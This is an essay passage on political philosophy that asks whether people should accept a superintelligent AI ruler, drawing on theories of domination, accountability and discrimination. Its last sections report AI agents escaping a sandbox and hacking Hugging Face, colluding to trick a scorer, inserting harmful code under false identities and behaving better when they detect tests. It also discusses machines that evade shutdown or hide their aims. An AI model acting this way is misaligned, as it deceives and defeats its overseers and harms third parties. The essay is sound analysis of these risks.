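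One reader objected that DARPA would probably hand the machine to the government, just as Oppenheimer didn't use the atomic bomb to take over. But Oppenheimer would have needed pilots, engineers and soldiers to go along with him, and a machine that could do their work would remove that obstacle. Another reader pointed out that there might be many superintelligences instead of one. This is a better objection, because the argument needs a single machine or controller that can defeat all the rest.

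The DARPA example involves a human whose machine obeys him, and that should worry the voters at least as much as the machine's offer. If a prime minister had a drafter that followed all his orders, he could become just as hard to remove. Voting no protects the citizens from one unchecked ruler, but they also need to know who controls the drafter.

Some republicans would try to distinguish the drafter from the ruler. Dorothea Gädeke argues that a mere opportunity to overpower someone isn't domination. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, explains that on this account domination requires power that rests on a robust, structural asymmetry. A mugger in a park has power over whoever walks by, but no social standing above them. The drafter's ability to seize the police might be like the mugger's opportunity, whereas accepting its offer would give it a lasting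 position above everyone. The comparison is limited, however, because people can avoid the park, but a superintelligence could overpower them at any time.

### How likely the power is to be used

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer define freedom as the absence of interference, and they argue that their theory can account for any freedom lost to unused power. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* reports their view that a person's overall freedom depends partly on the probability that others will interfere with her in future. On this view, people under arbitrary power are usually less free because they face a higher probability of interference.

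Carter and Kramer can therefore explain why a slave is unfree even on a day when nobody touches her. Carter and Shnayderman point out that liberals also count interference that would happen only if a person acted differently as a limit on freedom, and they cite Joel Feinberg's comparison of liberties to railway lines. A barrier across a line limits where a passenger can go, even if she never wants to go past it. A slave who escapes beatings by flattering her master is unfree because she can't speak her mind without being punished.

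A friendly machine is a harder case, because it may put up no barriers. Suppose an elected government has a 1 per cent chance each year of unlawfully shutting down a newspaper, and the machine has a one-in-a-million chance. Over fifty years, the chance that the paper is shut down at least once is about 40 per cent under the government and one in twenty thousand under the machine. If nothing else differs, Carter and Kramer have to say the paper's editor is freer under the machine, while a republican will say she is freer under the government, because she could fight the shutdown in court or help to vote the government out.

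Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether the two sides are describing the same thing or two different things that tend to occur together. The answer hardly matters for human despots, because they so often use their power, but we have to decide which it is when the ruler is a machine that almost certainly never would.

Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or it may only be possible *that* such an agent will appear. The likelihood of interference is a reason to worry in both cases. But in the first case you can also complain that somebody actually has power over you, and that complaint doesn't shrink as the likelihood falls. Probability still has a place in the theory, and Frank Lovett and Pettit say in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that non-domination itself should be as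 probable as possible.

It is doubtful that the further complaint is serious enough to outweigh the benefits. The examples that make it persuasive involve masters and husbands, whose moods change, and it is hard to judge an imagined master who is certain to stay kind without thinking of those who might not. Someone who would give up large reductions in poverty to avoid a one-in-a-million risk has to value independence very highly for its own sake. Many people do, but others could reasonably disagree.

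The voters don't know the real probability, though. The editor can't look inside the machine to check the one-in-a-million figure, and she will have no remedy if it is wrong. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, describes republican unfreedom as being subject to a risk of arbitrary interference, and argues that in specific circumstances this unfreedom can depend on what people are warranted in believing about the risk. Courts and elections are useful partly because they still work when people have misjudged a ruler, so Carter and Kramer also have a reason to want them.

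### Whether everyone dominates everyone

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, objects in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that if the mere possibility of harm is enough for domination, we can never escape it. Your neighbours could band together against you. They almost certainly won't, but the friendly superintelligence almost certainly won't harm us either. If we are unfree because the superintelligence could harm us, it seems that we should also be unfree because our neighbours could.

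Pettit replies that the neighbours aren't yet an agent. They could form a group with power over you, but no existing group has that power. For a crowd to dominate someone, its members must know that the others would back them. In a café full of hostile racists, the customers dominate a black visitor if each knows that the rest would join him in telling her to leave.

With this reply, the objection no longer applies to ordinary life, and the case against a superintelligence becomes more precise. Domination by a superintelligence is only a possibility until someone builds it, after which a single agent exists that could interfere at will. An army could also overthrow a government, but a general who ordered a coup would need thousands of soldiers to obey, and each would have to wonder what the others would do. A machine that directly controlled the weapons would not need soldiers to obey it.

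However, Pettit's reply has an odd consequence. He thinks an agent has the power to interfere only if it is aware of its means of interfering. A drafter that could take control of the police but hadn't realized this would therefore not dominate anyone, and the citizens would lose their freedom as soon as it realized this. Pettit would say that domination was only likely until then, which is consistent with his view but wouldn't reassure the citizens.

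Other critics point out that republicans rely on institutions so that people don't have to depend on anyone's goodwill, yet institutions work only if enough people are willing to uphold them. A court can't stop a president if the police ignore its rulings. So citizens of a republic also depend on other people's character, and the machine's supporters could ask why depending on its character is worse. The best answer is that a republic depends on many people, who are unlikely to all become corrupt at once, whereas a country ruled by the machine depends on one agent.

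### Rule with nobody above

So far the theory of domination has counted against artificial rulers, but in *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) use it to defend automation. They argue that systems that replace human discretion in applying the law, such as cameras that issue traffic fines or algorithms that decide on bail, can make people freer and more equal.

Sparks and Jayaram begin by pointing out that someone has to interpret a law to apply it. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has to decide what is suspicious, and a citizen who wants to avoid a search has a reason to humour him. Pettit thinks discretion like this is acceptable if citizens have equal influence over the law, can contest decisions and have good reason to trust the officials. In his view, anyone who still dislikes a decision has just had "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram suspect that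 people the police have searched will disagree. They argue that an automated system can't dominate anybody because it has no will of its own. It applies the same rule every time, and nobody needs to flatter it or worry about its mood.

The obvious reply is that somebody designed the system and may be using it to dominate others. Sparks and Jayaram accept this when a bank's lending algorithm serves the bankers' interests and customers can't challenge it. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, says the same of social media algorithms, which give companies unaccountable influence over users and elections. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system reduces domination when the people's representatives put it in place, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone could accept.

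Sparks and Jayaram make a parallel argument about equality. In their view, an official who interprets the rules in bad faith puts himself above the citizens, while a machine has no private ends to serve. They borrow from Kolodny, who has written favourably of inherited laws on the ground that nobody is socially inferior to the dead. People who obey a law from 1750 aren't submitting to anyone now alive, and Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of people who obey a machine.

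They nevertheless feel uneasy about a machine that sends people to prison. A defendant can resent a cruel judge, who may feel the force of that resentment, but can only criticize an algorithm, not sensibly resent it. They compare this with a caste system, in which the lower castes aren't allowed to blame the higher ones, and suggest that living as equals may require being able to judge our judges in return. They aren't sure of this, and add that relationships in a society differ from those in a marriage.

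Sparks and Jayaram discuss systems that apply laws humans have made. A camera that fines drivers doesn't rule in the way the machine in the referendum would, and accepting the machine's offer would abolish contestability. Still, if they are right that a machine can't dominate because it has no will, the central objection to the offer seems to fail.

### Agents and persons

Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. On his account, an agent may have a ready plan for each of a few emergencies, as a team of lifesavers on a beach might, or work out new plans as problems arise, as a local council does. Neither group has a mind of its own in the way a person does, so agency in this sense doesn't seem to require consciousness.

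A traffic camera barely qualifies, if at all, but a machine that can write a budget for an unexpected recession clearly does, and it could hardly govern well otherwise. So Sparks and Jayaram's argument works best for simple systems and fails for the one in the referendum. They concede in a footnote that a highly advanced AI might have something equivalent to a will, in which case people could properly blame it. By the same reasoning, such an AI could dominate people.

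Kolodny, by contrast, thinks people object to slavery and caste because of inferiority, in which one person stands beneath another in a social hierarchy. *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022) argues that rights against invasion and interests in improvement can't account for many familiar political complaints, and conjectures that claims against inferiority explain the rest. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny calls domination an "unstable amalgam" of worries about invasion and hierarchy. On his view, only natural individuals can be inferior or superior to each other. Pettit quotes him as saying it would be a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body.

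A human dictator is plainly everyone's superior. Under a machine that nobody controls, citizens would have equal influence over the laws because none of them would have any. If the machine can't be a superior, nobody would stand above anybody else. A voter with Kolodny's view could therefore reject the human dictator and accept the unchecked machine. She would have a principled reason for treating the two rulers differently because of what they are, this time in the machine's favour. She might still object to the machine, since Kolodny grants that being subject to an alien power is in some way objectionable even when that power isn't a superior's, though he considers inferiority the more serious complaint.

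Pettit objects that Kolodny's account depends too much on attitudes. In *The Pecking Order*, greater power subordinates someone only if the stronger party uses or endorses it, or the weaker one submits to it. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit says that if Torvald were entirely kind and regretted having that power, Kolodny would have to consider Nora's problem solved. Kindness and regret wouldn't exempt a ruler in the same way, because governing means using power.

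The two theories give different verdicts depending on what the unchecked machine is:

| What the machine is | Does it dominate the citizens? (Pettit) | Are they its inferiors? (Kolodny) |
|---|---|---|
| A tool without a will | No, but whoever controls it may | No, but they may be inferior to whoever controls it |
| An agent that is not a person | Yes | No |
| A person | Yes | Probably, unless only natural persons count |

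The last entry is uncertain because Kolodny seems to have bodies like states and corporations in mind when he denies that anyone can be inferior to an artificial person. Nobody meets a corporation and feels looked down on by it. A machine that talked with citizens, judged them and expected their respect would be much more like a king, and it would be odd if people couldn't be its inferiors just because it was manufactured.

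This is awkward for critics who compare the refusal to racism, because the comparison is most convincing if the machine is a person. But in that case, accepting the offer would give everyone else a superior they could never remove, and the voters can refuse it for the same reason they would refuse a king.

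## Whether a machine ruler could be held to account

A voter who rejects the machine for the same reason she would reject a king should at least consider a machine that the people can dismiss. Suppose that after the machine loses the referendum, voters are offered a second proposal. It would govern for five years at a time, publish its reasons and obey the courts, and parliament could dismiss it at any time by a simple majority. She may still doubt, with some reason, that these checks would work on a machine, because such checks were designed for human rulers, who are vain, fear prison and eventually die.

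### What a ruler has to explain

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, separates three questions about power in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022): what people use it for, how they use it, and who has the right to use it. A good record answers only the first. Lazar assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, and rejects the view that competence alone is enough.

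Lazar's theory of procedural legitimacy sets out how power should be exercised. Rulers must keep within limits that others have set in advance. They must follow public rules, treat like cases alike, and let people see the evidence against them and reply to it. People must also be able to challenge their rulers' decisions and, in the end, replace them. The machine's first offer failed nearly all of these requirements, while its second promises to meet them all. Lazar does not object to machines as such. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he argues that the power people exercise through algorithms can be justified if it serves the right ends, follows the right procedures and is held by those with the authority to exercise it.

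Lazar adds that it must be possible to tell whether a ruler meets these standards. Suppose a town uses a secret computer system to choose a hundred litter constables at random, tells only the people it has chosen, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up a can. She can't show that she has any authority over you, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any.

A ruler owes an explanation mainly to the political community that authorises its power, and only partly to the person a decision affects. A farmer who rightly loses a subsidy through a secret procedure may have no complaint about the secrecy, but his fellow citizens do. They needn't understand every detail, as long as a "reasonably competent" citizen could find out, by asking, whether the ruler is acting legitimately.

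### Giving reasons

Lazar gives three reasons why AI systems are opaque: companies keep them secret, they have too many parts for any one person to grasp, and machine learning finds patterns that even experts can't interpret. A law could end the secrecy, and human governments also have systems too complex for one person to understand, such as tax codes. The third problem seems peculiar to machines.

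But people are also bad at explaining themselves. In 2005 Swedish psychologists showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face they found more attractive, and then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the time people didn't notice and explained why they had chosen it, sometimes praising earrings that the person they had really chosen wasn't wearing. Ministers are probably no better at reporting why they favoured a bill, and some also lie. Congress got proof that Richard Nixon had tried to block the FBI's Watergate inquiry from recordings he had made of his own conversations.

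A machine ruler would be easier to hold to account than a human one in one respect, because it can be copied. Auditors could send ten thousand copies the same claim for a disability pension, changing only the claimant's name, and see whether the decision changed. They could not test a minister this way, though a clever machine might recognise that it was being tested.

Consistency alone does not justify a machine's decisions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar as holding that a system that governs must also show that its training data are good evidence and that it makes the right decisions for the right reasons. A machine could refuse pensions with perfect consistency for a bad reason that has nothing to do with the applicants' names.

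### Contesting a decision

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because a faulty accounting program called Horizon showed money missing from their tills. The accused had lawyers and could appeal, but English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office didn't disclose what it knew about the faults. Most of the convictions stood until the 2020s.

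A right to appeal a machine's decision does little good if the court believes the machine. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, doubts that human supervisors would often overrule an AI system, because they would face psychological and institutional pressure to agree with it. She quotes a Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung, who fears that these supervisors will mostly serve to take the blame.

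Judges review decisions by surgeons and engineers who know far more than they do, with the help of rival experts. For a machine ruler, the rival expert would probably have to be another machine. A copy of the ruler would have the same blind spots, so it could not review the ruler's decisions independently. Human officials at least differ from each other, and some of them leak documents or refuse orders. The appeal court would need a machine that different people had built from different data, and even that might not be independent enough if both machines had learned from the same books.

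### Sanctions

Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, is supposed to have complained that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. A machine ruler could not be punished in those ways either. A corporation can at least lose money, but the machine may own none.

Human officials are also harder to punish than people think. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's petition to sterilise her fifteen-year-old daughter. There was no hearing, and the girl had no lawyer and was told she was having her appendix out. She sued when she learned the truth, but the Supreme Court held that Stump was immune. Although no court could undo the sterilisation, Americans accept this immunity for judges partly because other courts can reverse their rulings.

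Whether the machine's immunity matters depends on what punishment is for. If the aim is to deter, parliament could threaten to narrow the machine's powers, which would work if the machine wanted to finish its projects. If the aim is to reform, engineers may be able to change the machine's behaviour more reliably than prison changes a person's. But if the victims of a bad decision want whoever made it to suffer, the machine may be able to offer them only compensation and a correction.

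### Removing and rewriting

If parliament dismissed a machine ruler, it could shut down every copy it knew of and still not be sure that it had found them all. With a human ruler, there is only one person to confine. Napoleon's enemies removed him in 1814 and sent him to Elba, but he escaped and ruled France again for about a hundred days. They then sent him to Saint Helena, and he never ruled again.

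A machine ruler would not die in office. Franco did in 1975, and three years later Spain had a democratic constitution. Death doesn't reliably end a dictatorship, since power in North Korea has passed from father to son twice, but it removes a ruler without anyone's cooperation, which a five-year term cannot do. Human rulers have often abolished their own term limits, and a machine that did so could stay in power for centuries.

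In one way, the machine would be easier to dismiss than a person. A country that sacks a good finance minister loses what she knows, whereas parliament could go back to last year's version of the machine. Parliament could also rewrite the machine, which no constitution provides for with a president, and might remove one bad habit while leaving everything else as it was.

Anyone who could rewrite a machine ruler at will would be the real ruler. A dozen engineers with the right passwords could carry out a coup without force, and the public might not notice. The power to rewrite the machine would therefore need its own checks, such as publishing every change and having outsiders verify it.

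The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024), a law professor at Peking University, objects that a private company chose these principles. He proposes that citizens draft an AI constitution through hearings and assemblies, and that developers be required to use it in training every leading model in those citizens' jurisdiction. He calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that the training works as its developers claim. Even if it does, the public would know the principles but not always how the system had reached a particular decision.

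### When nobody can follow the ruler

In *The threat of algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) sets privacy aside and asks whether relying on algorithms undermines the legitimacy of public decisions. He models the threat of algocracy, or rule by algorithm, on Estlund's argument against rule by those who know best. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of some decisions, or accommodate them by finding ways to keep up, which might include enhancing human abilities. Danaher thinks neither is likely to succeed without risking other things we value, and that we may be creating procedures that leave people fewer chances to take part.

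In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) examines a case much closer to the second offer, in which a superintelligent system has authority over a limited field, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions can override or dissolve the system and must renew its mandate periodically, and it sincerely tries to do its job. Rost judges the system on six dimensions and treats failure on any one as enough to reject a proposal.

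| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Accountability | The ruler is open, answers questions and faces sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
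| Non-domination | Citizens can contest and control it | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | If it fails, the rest of the system keeps working | Structural failure that better design might fix |

These findings rest on an assumption that Rost calls cognitive comparability, which is that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Theories of government depend on it, and he thinks nobody has had to state it because it has always been true. A central banker knows more than the legislators who question her, but their staff economists can help them tell whether she has met her inflation target, and they can replace her if her explanations are evasive. One check makes up for the weakness of another. When the ruler is far more capable than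 its overseers, Rost argues, the checks weaken together, because each needs somebody who can judge how well the ruler is doing.

He thinks legitimacy fails because people couldn't follow the machine's reasoning even with full access to it. He calls this incomprehensibility and distinguishes it from opacity, which better tools for inspecting AI might cure. A judge's 200-page opinion, by contrast, is hard to read, but a diligent citizen can get through it. Non-domination fails because citizens would have a formal right to override the machine but couldn't use it well, and no reform of parliament would give them that ability.

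Subsidiarity fails more gradually. Legislatures that saw the machine succeed would give it more subjects to govern, and in a crisis it would exceed its mandate and be forgiven. The boundaries between subjects are vague, so a machine in charge of water could soon justify regulating farming. Resilience fails because so much depends on one system. Rost suggests that courts could police the boundaries and that several machines could check one another, but he doesn't work out how.

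Rost's treatment of accountability and corrigibility seems too hopeful. He calls failures that technical progress might resolve "contingent", and concedes that the word may understate the problem with accountability. His companion analysis, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), lists accountability, legitimacy and non-domination among the dimensions that suffer most as the gap in ability widens. A machine might accept correction because it wants to, because its design makes resistance impossible, or because it is too weak to resist. Rost says that the first assumes we can give AI the right aims, that nobody has demonstrated the second at this level of ability, and that the third contradicts the description of the machine. He leaves open that the machine might conclude that it should accept correction to keep people's trust. Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458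 BC, gave up power after sixteen days, but other Romans could have punished him if he had kept it.

Rost expects readers to object that a superhuman ruler is bound to fail standards made for humans. He replies that the standards aren't rigged, because they give mixed results for sentencing software, central banks and the European Union. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish between institutions, but not that citizens need to follow a ruler's reasoning, which someone who cares only about outcomes never accepted. Rost's better reply to that person is that somebody still has to measure the outcomes, and a ruler that understands the statistics better than its auditors do can shape what they measure.

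His argument is about ability, so it would apply equally to an equally able human, and mostly wouldn't apply to a machine no cleverer than a good finance minister. Voters who rely on it are refusing a candidate because the candidate is too able for them to supervise. That is ordinary prudence in other fields, though it sounds perverse. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after its managers left a trader in Singapore alone because he seemed to be making them a fortune. They didn't understand how, and he was actually hiding enormous losses.

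### Judges who could stand trial

The last usual check on rulers is that they live under their own laws. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) give this as the main reason to keep human judges and jurors, even if machines outperform them. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to the same kind of decisions. A juror can look at the defendant and think that she could have been in the defendant's place. They conclude that the law will be ready for robot judges when there are also robot defendants.

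This argument requires that a ruler be able to stand trial, whatever its species or what it is made of, so a machine that could stand trial would qualify. The argument also rightly excludes a human ruler who is immune from prosecution. Nobody can prosecute the British king, which troubles few people because he doesn't try anyone. But a voter who rejects a machine ruler on these grounds must also reject a king who ran the courts and kept that immunity.

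But role-reversibility may be too strict a requirement, because it could also disqualify human judges. An immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, and a middle-aged judge in a juvenile court will never again be a juvenile. If judges must be subject to exactly the decisions they make, these courts are illegitimate. If they need only live under the law in general, a machine that could lose its office or its freedom of action for breaking the law would meet part of the requirement.

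Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. If its purpose is to stop judges from imposing penalties they would think monstrous to face themselves, a machine that reliably imposed fair penalties wouldn't need that restraint. The reply is weaker if the purpose is self-rule, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also mention, because citizens judged by a machine are not being judged by one another, however fair the sentence.

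In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. A machine could shorten sentences as often as a merciful judge does. They would presumably deny that this was mercy, and they may be right that the word doesn't apply, but a prisoner released a year early might not care whether it does.

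### Someone to bear the weight

Until Britain stopped hanging murderers in the 1960s, the home secretary had to decide whether to reprieve each condemned prisoner. Some home secretaries found this the worst part of the job. Susienka would say the prisoners deserved someone who felt that way. She argues that a person facing life in prison, or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for that particular life and takes responsibility for it, which she calls bearing the moral weight.

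She thinks that what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which we owe to people simply as persons, requires it. Her argument applies even if the AI system always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. The system bases its conclusions on data about other people, she says, while a defendant deserves a judgement about his own case. She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions harm themselves. A judge who has to apply a harsh law in person keeps asking whether the law is right, and citizens who leave these questions to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society.

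Her standard also condemns an indifferent human. She writes that such a decision "ought not leave us cold", so a home secretary who signed death warrants without opening the files would fail it. She therefore isn't favouring humans for their own sake. But her standard raises a difficulty, because nobody dismisses a judge for feeling nothing, and a defendant can't easily tell whether a judge is moved or pretending to be. He can see whether the judge read the file and answered his arguments, and a machine could do both.

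Susienka considers the objection that she unfairly assumes AI systems aren't moral agents. She answers that they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share, and sees no reason to expect them to acquire self-reflection. If a machine did have these things, most of her case against it would fail. She adds that it would still lack the obligations people have to one another. This point is less convincing, because many of a judge's duties to a defendant come with the job. The foreign magistrates Italian cities hired, for example, took on such duties when they arrived.

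The argument also applies to only part of government. A judge has one defendant in front of her, but a minister who divides a hospital budget among ten million people can't consider each person's life and has to rely on statistics, as a machine does. So Susienka gives a strong reason for a human to decide on pardons and prison sentences, and a much weaker one for a human to run the treasury. She leaves the question of where to draw the line to public debate, and concedes that people whom human courts have long treated unfairly may prefer a machine.

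### How long mistakes last

Courts and elections are slow and sometimes overturn good decisions, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes might still do better without them. That depends on how many mistakes each kind of ruler makes and how long they last. Suppose a country takes 400 major decisions over 40 years, ten each year. An unchecked machine gets 1 per cent of them wrong and never reverses any. Its four mistakes are spread evenly over the period, so they last 20 years on average and add up to 80 years of error. Elected ministers get 5 per cent wrong, but voters or courts reverse each mistake after four years, so their 20 mistakes also add up to about 80 years.

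Over 80 years, the two would no longer be tied. The machine would make eight mistakes lasting 40 years on average, or 320 years of error, while the ministers would make 40 mistakes totaling about 160 years of error. Doubling the period doubles the total error when others correct a ruler's mistakes, but quadruples it when the mistakes stand.

The result changes again if the machine corrects itself. In the table, the machine takes two years to correct any mistake it notices. In the last case, the machine is accountable to overseers, who reverse its four mistakes after four years but also wrongly overturn eight good decisions for four years each.

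| Who decides | Years of error over 40 years |
|---|---|
| Unchecked machine that never corrects itself | 4 × 20 = 80 |
| Elected ministers | 20 × 4 = 80 |
| Unchecked machine that notices every mistake | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Unchecked machine that notices half its mistakes | (2 × 2) + (2 × 20) = 44 |
| Accountable machine with fallible overseers | (4 × 4) + (8 × 4) = 48 |

A machine that notices even half its mistakes does slightly better than one with overseers. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and the ones the machine misses are likely to be worse. It would notice a leaking dam, but if it closed village schools because children learn more in large ones, and gave no weight to what the villages lost, the decision would still look right by its own figures. If each unnoticed mistake is counted as three times as bad, the total rises from 44 to 124.

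The figure for ministers is also generous, since the Horizon convictions show that human institutions can take twenty years to admit a mistake. If reversing a mistake took eight years on average, the ministers' total would be 160. Voters can't find out which row of the table describes an unchecked machine, because the only evidence that it corrects its mistakes would come from the machine itself.

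### A standard that no machine can meet

Suppose voters decide that every ruler must be able to go to prison. The rule doesn't mention machines, but it excludes them all. Lawyers call such a rule indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in the United States, if it puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down a power company's demand for high-school diplomas and test scores. These requirements kept most black workers out of the better jobs, and the company couldn't show that either was related to job performance.

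A rule that excludes a whole group may still be sound. The eyesight requirement for bus drivers excludes blind people, but it wrongs nobody because drivers need to see. The more useful question is whether a narrower rule would serve the same purpose. Alabama once required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh 120 pounds, which ruled out about two-fifths of women and hardly any men. The state argued that guards had to be strong, but the Supreme Court said in 1977 that it should test for strength directly.

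The prison requirement fails in the same way. If its purpose is to make rulers behave, voters should ask for some effective means of correcting them, and a machine that parliament could rewrite might qualify. The demand that people be able to remove a ruler does not fail this way, because removal protects people when every other check has failed, and no narrower rule would do that. If no machine can meet this demand, because nobody could be sure of finding every copy, excluding machines is as reasonable as excluding blind people from driving buses. The demand for reasons that citizens can follow is somewhere in between. It is strongest on questions such as assisted dying, where results are hard to measure, and weakest where anyone can count the results.

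Even a sound rule can be a pretext for prejudice. Southern U.S. states used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting, while registrars often passed white applicants who could barely read. A voter who demands intelligible reasons from a machine, but has never minded a human leader who gave none, is applying a standard unequally in much the same way.

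## Whether distrust of machines is a fair inference

A voter may hold machines and human leaders to the same standards and still trust the machine less. She objects to rulers whose values nobody can verify, and she treats being a machine as a sign of that. Car insurers draw similar inferences about young drivers, but employers once drew them about women too.

### Judging by the average

Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges an individual by the average of a group because information about the individual is poor. Edmund Phelps gave the standard model in 1972. An employer can't observe how good an applicant is, but he has a test score and knows the average for the applicant's group. If *r* is the reliability of the test, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one, his best estimate is:

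*r* × score + (1 − *r*) × group average

Suppose one group averages 60 and another 50, and an applicant from each scores 80. If *r* is 0.5, the employer should expect 70 from the first applicant and 65 from the second. If *r* is 0.9, he should expect 78 and 77. He can make these estimates without disliking anyone, and as long as the averages are accurate, he will make fewer errors than an employer who ignores them.

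Judging an individual by a group average can be wrong even when the average is accurate. Los Angeles once made women in its water and power department pay about 15 per cent more into the pension fund than men, because women live longer on average. But many women die younger than the average man, and they would have paid extra without drawing a pension for longer. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 1978.

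One explanation of the wrong is that such policies penalize individuals for what other members of their group are like. Eidelson thinks it is also that respecting people's autonomy includes giving weight to what they have made of their own lives, which an employer fails to do if he looks only at their group. Low opinions can also be self-fulfilling. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that people who expect employers to underrate them have less reason to train. And if a group's average is low because of past injustice, relying on it adds to the harm.

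None of this makes every such judgement wrong. Few people object when insurers charge eighteen-year-olds more, partly because everyone is eighteen once.

### What carries over to machines

Making a machine bear the consequences of other machines' faults, or disrespecting its autonomy, wrongs it only if it has moral status. A history of oppression also doesn't explain how machines behave on average. The worry about self-fulfilling opinions applies better to machines. Their record is very short compared with thousands of years of human government, but it will never get longer if voters refuse for that reason to give any machine even a minor office.

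Distrust of machines can be mistaken even if it wrongs nobody, and Phelps's formula suggests that it often would be. Examiners can test a machine a million times, so *r* should be close to 1 and the average for machines should hardly matter.

Copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy takes bribes, the others probably would too in the same situation. Judging a copy by its model's record is therefore much fairer than judging a man by his brother's. Judging one model by another's record is less fair, because different companies may have trained them in different ways.

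People also predict each other from what they have in common. We expect a new finance minister to want sleep, money and her colleagues' good opinion, and we would be right about most ministers without testing them. A machine has no children who will live in the country it governs, so voters have to rely much more on its tests and record. But human needs and ties can also make rulers more dangerous. Rulers have stolen for their children and killed because they feared for their own lives.

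### What AI agents did in 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had not intended this and that the models did it while trying to solve the tests.

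*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found when OpenAI let them examine the records. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. The investigation covered little more than a single week, and its terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

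Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and created false identities to vouch for the code. The attempt failed. Investigators later replayed the episode. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model carried on even when they told it that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. In replays that started from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. This evidence gives a voter much less reason to distrust those three models than to distrust Mythos 5.

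In September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation in internal tests. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

METR also keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some deception. The catalogue is evidence that such incidents happen, but not of how often, because it doesn't count the tasks that went well.

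### Good behaviour under observation

Even a million trials provide little evidence of how a machine will behave outside tests if it can detect when it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also identified tests as tests more often, and the researchers found that models behave better when they classify a situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the model detected that it was being tested.

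The problem has not gone away. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. NTV's *Yapay zeka saldırıdan vazgeçmedi* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its newer models are less prone to start an attack like the one in July, but also AISI's caution that it isn't clear how far such improvements will last in real use. In Phelps's terms, a machine that can recognise tests lowers *r*, so the voter has to rely on what she knows about machines in general.

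The record of the machine in the referendum has the same weakness, because ministers could overrule it throughout its twenty years. Suppose a voter starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine has aims she would hate. If a machine with such aims had a 20 per cent chance of revealing them in any year, it would go undetected for twenty years only about 1 per cent of the time, so the clean record should reduce her estimate to about 0.1 per cent. But if it were patient and had only a 1 per cent chance of revealing them each year, it would go undetected 82 per cent of the time, and her estimate should fall only to about 8 per cent.

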